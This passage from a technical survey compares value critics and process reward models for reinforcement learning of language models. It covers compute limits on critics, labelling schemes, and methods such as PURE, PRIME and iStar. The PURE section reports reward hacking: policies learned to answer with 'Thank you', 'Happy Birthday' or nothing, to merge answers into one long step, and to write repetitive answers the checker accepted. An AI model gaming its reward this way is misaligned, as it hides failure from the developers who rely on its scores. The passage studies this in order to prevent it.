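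The next premise is a limit on what the critic can compute. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Shan and colleagues cite a proof that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the network's width grows at most polynomially with the input's length and that its numbers have limited precision. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomially growing number of gates that can each test whether enough of their inputs are on.

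The argument then assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, as is widely believed. If TC⁰ contained the circuit problem, it would contain all of P, so under this assumption the circuit problem lies outside TC⁰. No one-pass critic can therefore compute these values exactly for circuits of every size. A larger critic may have more layers and so handle somewhat deeper circuits, but its number of layers is still fixed, and circuit depth has no limit.

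Written reasoning helps because each token the critic writes becomes input for its next pass. A critic that writes 300 tokens makes 300 passes in a row, and each can build on the earlier ones. Shan and colleagues cite other proofs that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

### Gaps between the theorem and a real critic

Feng and Zhong's theorem is about the value of the best policy, whereas a critic estimates the value of the policy in training. The theorem is still relevant to critics because the best policy in its construction is simple, which shows that a simple policy can have a value that is hard to compute. But the policy a developer is training may not have such a value.

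The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, but a critic only has to be accurate on the text its policy writes. That text already contains reasoning, so if the policy has written down ten intermediate results, the critic can read them instead of working them out.

Training also doesn't need exact values. In the circuit example, approximating the value is as hard as computing it, because the value is 0 or 1 and rounding any estimate that is off by less than 0.5 gives the exact value. But a critic of mathematical solutions can often do reasonably well by detecting signs of trouble, such as a policy that keeps repeating itself, without working out how the solution will end. The theorem doesn't show how large the remaining error would be.

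GenAC's reasoning critic writes about 300 tokens on average and at most 1,024, while the solutions it reads average about 2,000, so it usually cannot finish a solution itself to see how it turns out. A critic with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens is also confined to TC⁰, because 1,024 passes through a fixed number of layers still add up to a fixed number of layers. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning length is bounded in practice. Reasoning does give the critic many more steps in sequence, but only experiments can show how much they help.

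### Critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Shan and colleagues trained critics of five sizes to predict the values of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. They trained each size with ten random seeds, and tuned the learning rate and amount of training for each size of one-pass critic. They measured the critics' squared error at 14,190 points in solutions to 1,024 problems, using the average outcome of 16 continuations from each point as the true value.

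The one-pass critics had similar average errors at every size, but their errors varied sharply between runs at the same size. The reasoning critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the critics got larger and varied much less between runs.

In a separate comparison on the same kind of problem, a one-pass critic had a mean squared error of 0.067 and a reasoning critic had one of 0.053, which correspond to typical errors of 0.26 and 0.23. Sampling noise in the reference values adds at most 0.016 to either mean squared error, so the reasoning critic's typical error is at least 0.19, about as large as the effect of the good search in the running example. Compared with the one-pass critic, the reasoning critic reduced the mean squared error by 20% on problems like those in training and by 49% on unfamiliar, graduate-level science questions.

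The flat result for one-pass critics fits the expressiveness argument, but the variation between seeds fits it less well. A limit on what a network can represent is the same for every seed, so if some runs of a given size do much better than others, something in training must be keeping the worse runs below that limit. Li and colleagues' sparser training also made a one-pass critic more accurate, which would have been impossible if the critic had already been as accurate as its form allowed.

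The reasoning and one-pass critics also differed in other ways. GenAC's reasoning critic gives an integer from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give a value between 0 and 1. The one-pass critics had an ordinary output layer that can produce any number, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found this unbounded range harmful. The reasoning critics' prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. They also gave one value per segment of about 120 tokens, while the one-pass critics trained on every token. These differences may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but they do not obviously explain why only the reasoning critics improved with size, which is the best evidence for the argument.

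In another experiment, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* gave a one-pass critic the reference answer to each problem, and the results add some further support. The true value stays the same, because the problem already determines the answer, but the critic no longer has to work it out. The critic then explained more of the variation in outcomes, as we would expect if it had been short of computation. The policy also learned faster, though on a small training set its score on new problems peaked earlier and then declined.

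### Why a value belongs to a policy

The same text can have different values under different policies. In the running example, the good search results have a value of 0.6 for the agent, which picks the right page 60% of the time. They would have a value of 0.86 for an agent that picked the right page 95% of the time and was otherwise the same. A critic that sees only the search results cannot tell which value is right.

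Shan and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking GPT-5 to estimate values for their 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the mean squared error with and without the policy's size and average success rate in the prompt.

| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
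| The same model after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after also training on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Answering 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25, so the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did worse than that. Imitation brought it close to GPT-5, and training on outcomes then took it well past. In that last stage, the critic reads a partial solution, gives a value v, and receives the reward

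1 − (R − v)²

where R is the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when v equals the policy's true chance of success from that point, so the critic learns how often this policy succeeds. Skipping the imitation stage raised the final error only to 0.056.

Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor result to its lack of knowledge about the policy. Giving GPT-5 two facts about the policy reduced its error by about a fifth, which supports this, but GPT-5 may also be bad at turning a correct assessment of a solution into a probability. A fairer test would give it a record of the policy's recent successes and failures, as V0 does for its evaluator. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may estimate better, but they would still need to know which policy is going to finish the solution. A judge's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it estimates values.

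### Better rankings and a small gain for the policy

Testing whether a critic can pick the best next step measures step-level credit more directly than its average error does. For each problem, Shan and colleagues sampled several possible next segments, estimated the value of each from 32 continuations, and checked how often the critic gave its top score to the one with the highest estimate.

| Candidates | Random choice | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
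|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The reasoning critic was clearly better, but it failed to pick the better of two candidates 29% of the time. Some of those failures may not be mistakes, because 32 continuations are often too few to show which of two similar candidates has the higher value.

The policy gained less. After 200 training steps, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with GenAC, 50.39% with VC-PPO (which uses a one-pass critic) and 50.22% with GRPO. Nearly nine tenths of GenAC's lead over VC-PPO came from two small sets of competition problems. Shan and colleagues also ran VC-PPO and GRPO two more times each. Over three runs, VC-PPO averaged 50.85%, with a best of 51.23%, and GRPO averaged 49.96%. GenAC's only run scored higher than all of these runs, but its lead over the VC-PPO average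 was about one point, and the VC-PPO runs differed by up to 0.84 points.

GenAC used λ = 1, so its critic supplied just a baseline, and the better rankings could only make the updates less noisy. GenAC did not test whether a reasoning critic is accurate enough for bootstrapping. Its critic writes new reasoning for each point, so the errors at neighbouring points may cancel less when one value is subtracted from the next.

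The extra computation is easy to count. Let P be the number of parameters in the policy, and suppose the critic is the same size. Generating or reading a token takes about 2P operations, and training on it takes 6P. GRPO generates each token, reads it once more to record its probability, and trains on it, for a total of 10P. PPO's critic also reads each token and trains on it, which makes 18P. GenAC's critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 in the solution, so it processes 3.5 tokens for each token of the solution:

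10P + 3.5 × 8P = 38P

This is 2.1 times as much compute as PPO uses and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. The difference in time may be larger, because generating tokens is slower than reading them. Shan and colleagues calculate that estimating the value at 10 points in each long solution, instead of 33, would lower the ratio to GRPO from 3.8 to 2.4. They gave every method the same number of attempts, rather than using the compute GRPO saved to sample more.

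### Evidence that larger critics help

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that larger critics work better. They used AsyPPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with a pair of one-pass critics, and tested critics of four sizes. The policy's best score rose with each increase in critic size, and they recommend the largest critics that fit in memory. Their published settings list one random seed. If size made no difference, four runs would still come out in increasing order one time in 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. The size threshold they found for single critics with a 14-billion-parameter policy also suggests that larger critics work better.

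One-pass critics can also be useful at much larger sizes. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 397 billion parameters with one-pass critics and compared them with a strong version of GRPO. The critic-based method led by 0.6 and 1.9 points with two 1.5-billion-parameter policies, by 4.1 points with a 35-billion-parameter policy, and by 2.2 points with the largest. In the three smaller cases, the critic also helped choose the training problems, which may account for part of the lead. The paper does not assess variation between training seeds. Since the critics grew along with the policies, these results do not show whether a larger critic would help the same policy more.

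Shen and colleagues also report that a 397-billion-parameter critic reached a lower loss in pretraining than a 35-billion-parameter one. But the two critics learned from different amounts of data about different policies, and some policies are easier to predict. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, even a perfect critic has an average loss of 2p(1 − p) where the chance of success is p. That is 0.5 if the policy succeeds half the time and 0.18 if it succeeds nine times in ten. The larger critic's loss could therefore be lower because its policy's outcomes were more predictable.

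Other findings in the same paper suggest why making the critic larger may not help much by itself. At the start of training, only 5% of the 35-billion-parameter policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% later. A critic of any size trained only on the early responses would learn to predict that long responses fail. Pretraining the critic on responses from policies of different strengths made its early predictions more accurate, although this critic also had about ten times as much data. Starting the output layer with smaller random weights lowered the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21.

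### How both results could hold

Shan and colleagues measured how accurately critics predict the values of a fixed policy after training. Liu and colleagues measured the score of a policy that kept changing while its critics were being trained. A larger pretrained model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Critics of every size could then end up with the same error on a fixed policy, even if the larger ones were more accurate at any given moment while the policy was changing. Hou and colleagues found that how closely the critic tracks the policy does matter, since their policy did worse when they updated its critic once per batch instead of twice.

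Random variation may also hide an effect of size or create a false one. If one-pass critics vary a lot from seed to seed, Shan and colleagues' averages could hide a modest benefit, while a few lucky runs could exaggerate it in Liu and colleagues' results. Averaging the predictions of two critics complicates the comparison further, because it removes some of the errors that come from an unlucky run.

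To settle this, researchers could train one-pass and reasoning critics of several sizes for the same policy, with about ten seeds each. Both kinds would need to output values between 0 and 1, receive the same information about the policy, and train at the same points in each solution. The researchers would measure the critics' errors and rankings against continuation estimates, first for a fixed policy and then at intervals while the policy trains, and would also record the policy's final score. If even the best one-pass runs did not improve with size, the expressiveness argument would be much stronger. If their errors fell with size, the earlier flat result probably came from how the critics were trained. If larger critics were more accurate only while the policy was changing, both existing results could be right.

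Artificial problems would test the argument more directly, because researchers can set how many calculations must be done in sequence. If the argument is right, the error of a critic that answers in one pass should rise sharply once a circuit is deeper than the critic's layers can handle. Adding layers should raise that limit more than widening them, and a critic that reasons in writing should get past it by writing more.

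## Process reward models

A critic predicts how often the current policy will succeed from each point. A PRM can also predict other things, and developers often train it before training the policy, on text from a different policy. It can therefore fit its labels well and still assign credit poorly.

### What a score can mean

A PRM may predict whether a step is correct, the chance of success after the step, or the change in that chance. Suppose a policy has a 0.6 chance of solving an algebra problem and writes these four lines:

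| Line | Correct? | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Makes a sign error | No | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Notices the error and repairs it | Yes | 0.65 | +0.2 |
| Finishes with the right answer | Yes | 1 | +0.35 |

The restatement gets full marks for correctness and none for progress. The sign error fails on correctness but lowers the chance of success only a little, because this policy often catches such mistakes. On a harder problem, a key idea might raise the chance from 0.05 to 0.3. A PRM that predicts the chance of success would score that idea below the sign error, because the chance is 0.3 after the idea and 0.45 after the error.

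The differences matter more once training adds up the scores as rewards. If a policy restates the question ten times and its chance of success stays at 0.6, its total reward is 10 when each correct line scores 1, 6 when each line scores the chance of success after it, and 0 when each line scores the change in that chance. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step with a strong second model's chance of success after it, and the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

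### Labels from people, continuations and models

Human labels usually record whether each step is correct. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) both used such labels for mathematical solutions, and Lightman's team released theirs as PRM800K, a dataset that later PRMs are often trained on. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that a verifier trained on step labels did about 8% better than one trained on final answers. However, people cannot label every new batch of solutions while a policy trains.

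Math-Shepherd replaced the human annotator with continuations generated from the end of each step, and uses their results to label the step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, distinguish a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds, from a soft label, which is the share that succeed. If each continuation has a 0.2 chance of success, a step with eight continuations gets a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time. Hard labels therefore mark many wrong steps as correct because the model sometimes repairs the error. They also mark many sound steps on difficult problems as wrong, since a step whose continuations each have a 0.05 chance of success gets a 0 about 66% of the time.

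*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on soft labels, which keep more information than hard labels but are still noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.2, estimating it from eight continuations gives a standard error of 0.14. Yuan and colleagues object that soft labels are too low when the model is too weak to finish a sound solution. This is a fault if the label should measure soundness, but the soft label is right on average if it should measure that model's chance of success.

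The sampling takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting such labels and training on them takes 38.8 times as much compute as training a model on outcomes. Google's OmegaPRM reduces the work by using binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A ten-step solution then needs about four tests instead of ten, but if the model recovers from an error, the search moves past it. Setlur and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute and found that it was best to sample more solutions when the amount was small and more continuations per step when it was large.

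*AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final outcomes, uses it to estimate the chance of success after every step, and labels each step by the relative change in that estimate. This requires no continuations, but any error in the verifier's estimates carries over into the labels.

A language model can also label steps by reading them, which is cheap, but the labels are only the model's judgement. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that a PRM can improve on the model whose judgement it learns from. Its PRM, trained without step labels, scored 8 to 14 points higher than a prompted language model on tests of finding errors.

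### Ranking answers and training on scores

Developers first used PRMs mainly to choose among finished answers. To do this, they sample N answers from a fixed policy, score every step, combine the scores into one number per answer and keep the best. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives an answer a low score if any of its steps scores low. It multiplies the step scores if the PRM classifies steps as right or wrong, and takes the lowest if the PRM uses another scale.

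Picking the highest-scoring of N answers limits how much a PRM's errors can be exploited, because it makes any given answer at most N times as likely as before. If the PRM overrates one answer in a million, the best of 64 will be an overrated answer at most once in about 16,000 tries. Training has no such limit, because each update makes the overrated answers more likely. This was one of DeepSeek's reasons for using PRMs to rank answers but not in large training runs.

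Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the step scores rather than taking their minimum. This can favor a flawed answer over a sound one. For example, an answer with four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the third step is an error, has a sum of 2.8 and a minimum of 0.1. A sound answer with two steps scored 0.9 and 0.8 has a lower sum, 1.7, even though its minimum is 0.8.

Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause, and their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), trains on the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. For the flawed answer, before subtracting a baseline, the two rules give:

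| Step | PRM's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 (error) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The sum gives the error more credit than the correct step after it. With these scores, the minimum gives the last step slightly less credit than the error. In Cheng and colleagues' example, wrong steps have negative scores, so a credit of 0 is higher than the error's credit.

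In practice PURE reweights the scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the reweighted scores add up to 0.10 for the flawed answer and 0.83 for the sound one.

Scoring an answer by its lowest step score favours short answers, because an extra step can lower that score but never raise it. If the PRM wrongly gives a sound step a low score 5% of the time, independently at each step, about 40% of sound ten-step answers and 92% of sound fifty-step answers will contain at least one low score.

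### What happened when PURE trained on a PRM

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems: one with outcome rewards alone, one with PRM scores alone, and one with PRM scores plus outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before | Outcomes | PRM | PRM and some outcomes |
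|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM reached the same accuracy as training on outcomes in about 30% as many steps on one benchmark. But when the scores were summed in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the policy's starting accuracy.

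The best average, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. The policy with that average scored 82.5% on AMC23, while the policies trained on outcomes alone and on the PRM alone both scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages are 46.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. The other two policies still lead outcome rewards by about 3.5 points without that test, so the combination probably does help, but by less than the 53.3% average suggests.

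With the minimum, reward hacking started later but still occurred. When training used PRM scores alone, accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the scores kept rising, and every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed this way. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for an opening pleasantry can't take into account that no solution follows. Outcome rewards on 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to stop this.

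The baseline led to a different exploit. When the team subtracted the average score per step, answers with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to write the whole answer as one very long step. The team fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

Training could collapse even with outcome rewards. In a run with doubled process rewards, it collapsed within five updates after the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not detect them either, because its training data contained no similar answers.

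### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success. They measure it for a second policy μ, called the prover, and add it to the ordinary credit, so the update for step t is

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · ( Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α · A_μ(sₜ, aₜ) )

Q is the trained policy's action value, A_μ is the prover's advantage for the same step, and α sets the weight of the progress reward. A separate model, the process advantage verifier, learns to predict A_μ from the prover's continuations.

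The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, A_μ equals Q minus a baseline, so on average the update only gets bigger by a factor of 1 + α. A very weak prover fails whatever the step was, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step was, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. For a simple family of provers, sample K answers from the policy and count a success if any is correct. If the policy's own chance is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a step that raises the policy's chance from 0.1 to 0.2:

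| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

The theory in *Rewarding Progress* also requires that the prover and the policy not differ too much on which steps are good. Under those conditions, even a prover weaker than the policy can help.

Experiments with Gemma policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters support this. Progress rewards led to accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone, and reached the outcome-only level in roughly a sixth of the training. The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Both policies overtook it within a few updates, but the fixed verifier continued to help. The policies trained with progress rewards also solved more problems when allowed many attempts, whereas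 the 2-billion-parameter policy trained on outcomes alone did worse than the starting model with 64 or more attempts. A plausible reason is that progress rewards reinforce useful steps in failed solutions, so the policy continues to try a wider range of approaches.

### Is step-level information necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each trajectory instead of the reward for every step. Their method fits step rewards whose sum matches each total, as some of the small evaluators described earlier do, and then trains on the fitted rewards. They prove that, with high probability, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's average total reward by at most about

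H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories, ℛ the set of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the data-collecting policy did. Learning from step rewards depends on the same C, so learning from total rewards alone increases the number of trajectories needed by at most a factor that grows as a power of H.

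This is surprising, because a fitted reward could be too high early in a trajectory and too low later, and still have the right sum. But when many openings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, the sums can all be right only if the error is nearly the same for every opening. An error that uniform does not change which policy looks best.

The proof assumes that the trajectories come from one fixed policy, that the true reward function is in ℛ, and that different trajectories can pass through the same state. The last assumption fails for language models, because the state is the whole text so far, and two texts that begin differently can never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes the ratio of probabilities for entire trajectories. If a new policy makes each token 1.1 times as likely, that ratio is about 14,000 for 100 tokens and more than 10⁴¹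 for 1,000. The bound is more informative for agents in environments whose states recur.

The theorem also compares data that gives only the total reward with data that gives the reward at each step. When the only reward is for success at the end, every step reward before the last is zero and the last is the outcome, so both kinds of data contain the same information. Human judgements and continuation results add information beyond this, so the theorem does not show that they are worthless.

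A second result bears more directly on PRMs. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid process reward, since

J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σₜ A_μ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over trajectories from π. J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage is also the policy with the highest J. The same is not true of action values. They construct a problem in which the best policy for rewards of Q_μ falls short of the true optimum by at least 1/3.

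This is consistent with the finding that provers must be chosen carefully. Over a whole deterministic trajectory, a prover's advantages add up to the outcome minus the prover's starting value, so the goal is right for any prover but no more informative than the outcome. The update in *Rewarding Progress* instead credits each step only for its own progress. This lets a good step in a failed solution earn extra credit, but it also introduces bias. For example, if a step raises the prover's chance of success by 0.4 but lowers the policy's by 0.1, the update with α = 1 still favours it.

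### Process rewards from the ratio of two models

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get a score for every token from a model trained only on outcomes. They define the score of an answer y as

r(y) = β · log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_φ is the language model being trained as the reward model, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training makes σ(r(y)), the score passed through the logistic function, match the outcome of 1 or 0. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm splits into a sum:

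r(y) = Σₜ β · log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Each term is an implicit process reward for one token. For example, let β = 0.05 and let the reference model give a token a probability of 0.2. The token's reward is +0.046 if the trained model gives it a probability of 0.5, and −0.115 if the trained model gives it 0.02.

The sum up to token t works as a kind of value. Let z be a continuation that the reference model writes from that point. The average of the probability ratio over such continuations is

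Σ_z π_ref(z) · π_φ(z)/π_ref(z) = Σ_z π_φ(z) = 1

so averaging exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations leaves only the ratio for the text already written. Taking logarithms gives

qₜ = β · log E[ exp(r(y)/β) | y₁…yₜ ]

where qₜ is the sum of the implicit rewards so far. It lies between the average final score, which it approaches when β is large, and the highest possible final score, which it approaches when β is small. Each token's reward is the change in qₜ, so this PRM measures a form of progress.

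The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It makes the partial sums consistent with the PRM's own final scores, but those scores may be wrong for continuations unlike the training answers. The identity also fixes the score of a bare prompt at zero, so the PRM cannot give every answer to an easy problem a positive score.

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. These PRMs picked better answers on MATH than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, on average over three generating models. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve the results further.

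### PRIME and iStar

An implicit PRM needs only outcomes for training, so developers can keep updating it on the policy's latest attempts. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PRIME that does this. After each batch, PRIME updates the PRM on the outcomes, computes a reward for every token, and adds the resulting credit to the credit from the outcome.

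PRIME needs no step labels or separate reward-model training stage, but it still trains a PRM alongside the policy. The PRM is a full language model that starts as a copy of the policy, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference. Training therefore involves three models of the same size, one more than PPO with a full-sized critic and no reference model.

Cui and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME learned from 2.5 times fewer samples than one trained on outcomes alone, and ended up scoring 6.9% higher on hard mathematics problems. They found that updating the PRM during training was essential. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller advantage. The finished PRIME model averaged 48.9% in their tests, while their own policy, trained from the same base model on outcomes alone, averaged 48.3%. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so this comparison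 does not isolate the effect of the PRM.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method, iStar, gives one reward per turn:

r(aₜ) = β · log [ π_φ(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history) ]

The reference π_old is the latest snapshot of the policy, whose probabilities training stores anyway, so iStar needs no frozen third model. It does train a separate PRM, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest merging it with the policy to save memory. The PRM learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, by minimising

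−log σ( Σ r(better attempt) − Σ r(worse attempt) )

where each sum runs over an attempt's turns. The method standardises the rewards over all turns in the group and adds them, with a weight, to the credit for the whole attempt. These are average success rates over three runs with 7-billion-parameter policies. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make mistakes that it cannot undo.

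| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the spread between runs, but the gain on VisualSokoban is clearer. In single runs on WebShop, scoring tokens instead of turns lowered the success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%. Adding the turn rewards to the outcome before computing credit, instead of standardising them separately, lowered it from 89.1% to 81.3%.

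iStar also works where nobody can check the outcome exactly. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, GPT-4o rated how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper describes its gains in hard situations as 14% and 48%, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. Those are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

### PRMs for an agent's turns

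A PRM for agents can also learn action values directly. According to Liu and colleagues, the AgentPRM framework (Choudhury, 2025) groups attempts that pass through identical states and learns a value for each turn. In the earlier example of eight search attempts, five used the good query and three of those succeeded, so the query would get a label of 0.6. GiGPO uses such counts only for the states it has matched, while a PRM trained on them can also score states that no attempt has visited. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed PRM may misjudge unfamiliar actions. Where states do not recur, the label for a turn is just the outcome of one attempt.

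Xi and colleagues (2025) gave the same name to a different PRM, which scores both the promise of a turn and the progress it makes. It therefore separates the chance of success from the change in that chance, as the algebra example suggests a PRM should.

More recent work applies PRMs to longer tasks with tools. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a data-analysis agent with process rewards and reached 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, ahead of the same agent trained on outcomes alone. With outcomes alone, the policy's entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and its reward stopped rising. With process rewards, the entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates desktop software, adding process credit at half weight to GRPO's credit.

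### How well PRMs find errors

ProcessBench is the most common test of PRMs in mathematics. The model reads a solution and must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the score, F1, as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores 0.

*FreePRM* (2025) lists results for several PRMs on the benchmark's four sets of problems, which run from grade-school level to olympiad level:

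| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math with Math-Shepherd's labels, 7 billion | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

On Omni-MATH, the PRM in the middle row recognised 95% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. You would expect this from labels that count a step as right whenever at least one continuation reaches the right answer, even if the step itself is wrong.

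Better labels improve PRMs considerably. PURE's PRM, trained on human labels, averaged 57.5. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team kept only the solutions on which continuations and a language model agreed on where the error was. Their PRMs averaged 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. A PRM trained on labels from continuations alone still averaged only 27.7 in a comparison in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

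These scores measure correctness, so they can underrate a PRM that predicts success. Such a PRM should give the sign error in the algebra example a fairly high score, which ProcessBench would count as a miss. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring how much the score changes across a step. It chooses the rule and threshold that work best on the benchmark's grade-school problems, so its benchmark results are slightly inflated.

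Tests of how accurately reward models judge agents' steps often rely on opinion. *RLAnything* (2026) compares its reward model's step judgements with the majority of eight assessments by a larger language model, and its predictions of success with real outcomes. The step comparison measures agreement with the larger model, which may have misjudged the same steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* instead uses CUARewardBench, which has annotations of the decisive good and bad actions in attempts by seven agents.

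### When the policy outgrows its PRM

As the policy improves, different kinds of PRM run into different problems. For a PRM trained on correctness labels, the labels stay valid, because whether a line of algebra is correct does not depend on who wrote it. But stronger policies take on harder problems, and the PRM has to be able to judge the harder steps. Skywork's score falls from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, which suggests that this ability can decline quickly as problems get harder.

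Labels for the chance of success depend on the policy that wrote the continuations, so they go out of date when the policy changes, as a critic's predictions do.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Yuan and colleagues made their training data with an 8-billion-parameter model and tested the resulting PRMs on answers from that model, a weaker one and a 70-billion-parameter one. The PRMs did well on average across all three, so a PRM can be useful for answers from models that did not produce its training data, at least for ranking. In training, a fixed verifier based on a 2-billion-parameter prover kept helping a 9-billion-parameter policy long after the policy had surpassed the prover, but that method also used the outcome reward in every update. When PURE's PRM was the only reward, it failed at step 270 because of answers that no normal policy would have written for its training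 set.

A PRM is easiest to keep up to date when its labels take little work to produce. A PRM trained on continuations needs about 80 new continuations for every ten-step solution that its developers relabel, and these get longer as the tasks do. PRIME and iStar need only the outcomes already collected to train the policy, but they must keep training a second language model for as long as the policy keeps changing.

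## LLM judges that assess steps

An LLM judge can assess steps without first learning to predict outcomes. It can also give reasons for its verdict, while a critic returns only a number.

What a verdict means depends on what the judge reads. A judge that reads only the text up to a step can check the step for errors or forecast its effect. If it reads the finished attempt, it can also take into account what the step led to. If it has the reference answer, it can compare each search result with what the agent needed to find. The judge may return a label, a score, the position of an error or a written critique. Developers can add a score to the credit from the outcome, use it to rank alternative actions, or use the judge only to choose where to run continuations. They can also put a critique in the policy's prompt and measure how the policy's probabilities change.

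### Labelling each search as good or bad

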